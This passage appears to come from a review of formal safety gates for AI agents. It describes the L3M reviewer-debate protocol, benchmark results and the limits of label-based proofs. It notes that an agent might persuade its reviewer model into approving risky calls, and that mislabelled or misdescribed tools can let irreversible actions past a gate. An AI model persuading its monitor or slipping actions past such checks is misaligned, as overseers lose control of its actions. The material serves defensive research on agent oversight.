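Each of Eisenach and colleagues' theorems covers one check. They argue informally that the checks work together, and they don't claim to have proved that a whole session is safe. They also have to trust the compiler, the operating system and a small amount of C code.

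### A debate before the human prompt

When L3M reviews a call, it starts a short exchange between two models:

1. A reviewer model reads the call and the agent's reason. It judges the call safe or risky, and may suggest a way to do the same job without review.
2. The agent can keep the call, switch to another method or withdraw it. If it keeps a call that the reviewer judged safe, the call runs.
3. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer judged risky, it has to defend its choice, and by default the reviewer considers the call once more.
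4. If they still disagree, L3M asks a person. In an unattended session it refuses the call, unless the operator has chosen otherwise.

Another theorem states that a reviewed call runs only after a "safe" verdict or a person's approval. It does not guarantee that the verdict is correct. The reviewer reads the agent's own reason for the call, which may leave out something important, such as where a value came from.

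### How much work needs no review

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much these limits reduced performance on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times in every configuration, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as reviewer.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Minutes per successful attempt |
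|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code without permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| L3M with review, disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 30.4 |
| L3M with review, disagreements refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 28.1 |
| L3M with only tools that need no review | 27.0% | 53.3 | 21.6 |

An agent using the tools that need no review solved about two thirds as many tasks as L3M with a command line. The gap was wider across individual attempts, with 18 successes against 34. Letting the agent write its own tools raised the share of tasks solved from 24.3% to 27.0%, a difference of one task. These figures don't measure how much work is reversible, because the tools that need no review include limited but irreversible ones.

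Review nearly doubled the number of model calls and made no clear difference to success. Only a quarter of all tool calls went to review, and the two models still disagreed on 2.4% of those, so a person would have been interrupted by about six prompts per 1,000 tool calls.

Nobody labelled the calls as harmful or harmless, so we don't know whether those were the right six. The reviewer objected to about a third of calls at first, but in nine out of ten second rounds it judged the call safe. The agent may have supplied a missing fact or just been persuasive. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its own reviewer to prevent such persuasion. A test with deliberately bad calls, like the one Anthropic ran with its human testers, could distinguish between these two possibilities.

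Even without review, L3M trailed Claude Code by a wide margin. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to a lack of tuning, but until someone tunes L3M, part of the gap could come from its design.

### Whether the labels are true

A proof about a gate usually shows that if a call is labelled irreversible, the gate holds it. If someone mislabels the database command that closes a customer's account as read-only, the gate lets the command through and the account closes. The proof is still valid, because it covers only calls labelled irreversible.

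L3M has this gap too, because it derives a tool's class from undo ceilings that people set. The recorded evidence for file edits includes a proof, but for read-only interfaces it consists only of the names of a check and an assumption. L3M doesn't use any of this evidence to decide whether to review a call. Even when an inverse is proved, the proof is about a model of the operation, and someone still has to show that the real file system behaves like the model.

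Other projects that use Lean draw the boundary in similar places. The gate in *Agenra* (2026) verifies that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before, but not that the reviewer made a good decision. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) lists crash recovery and the accuracy of the approval service's records among the things its proofs don't cover. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) does not claim that its monitor captures every relevant event in the operating system.

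Few tools have a meaningful label to verify. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a survey of 98,291 tools on public Model Context Protocol servers. Only 12.9% had a meaningful "destructive" or "non-destructive" hint, since the hint doesn't apply to tools marked as read-only.

The tool's code is one source of evidence. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code, and found that 9.9% didn't match. In about a quarter of the mismatches, or 2.5% of all the tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order straight away. An agent that trusted the description would have made an irreversible trade while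 expecting the tool to ask for approval first.

In a test on real tools, 96% of those the comparison flagged were truly inconsistent. But the comparison needs the source code, which most companies don't publish for their online services.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) runs a tool, compares its behavior with its description, and reports discrepancies such as an undeclared network connection. One discrepancy is enough to disprove a read-only label, but even a hundred runs without one can't prove the label correct, because the harmful case may need an argument that nobody tried. An operator can therefore raise a tool's class after one bad result, but should lower it only after inspecting the code or after the tool passes a varied set of recovery drills.

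Evidence of either kind applies to only one version of the tool. Metere ties each test result to a hash of the skill, so an edited skill has to pass again. Operators can do the same for any tool they run on their own computers. They can't hash an online service, so they have to repeat the drill on a schedule and send the tool's calls to the gate whenever the latest result is out of date.
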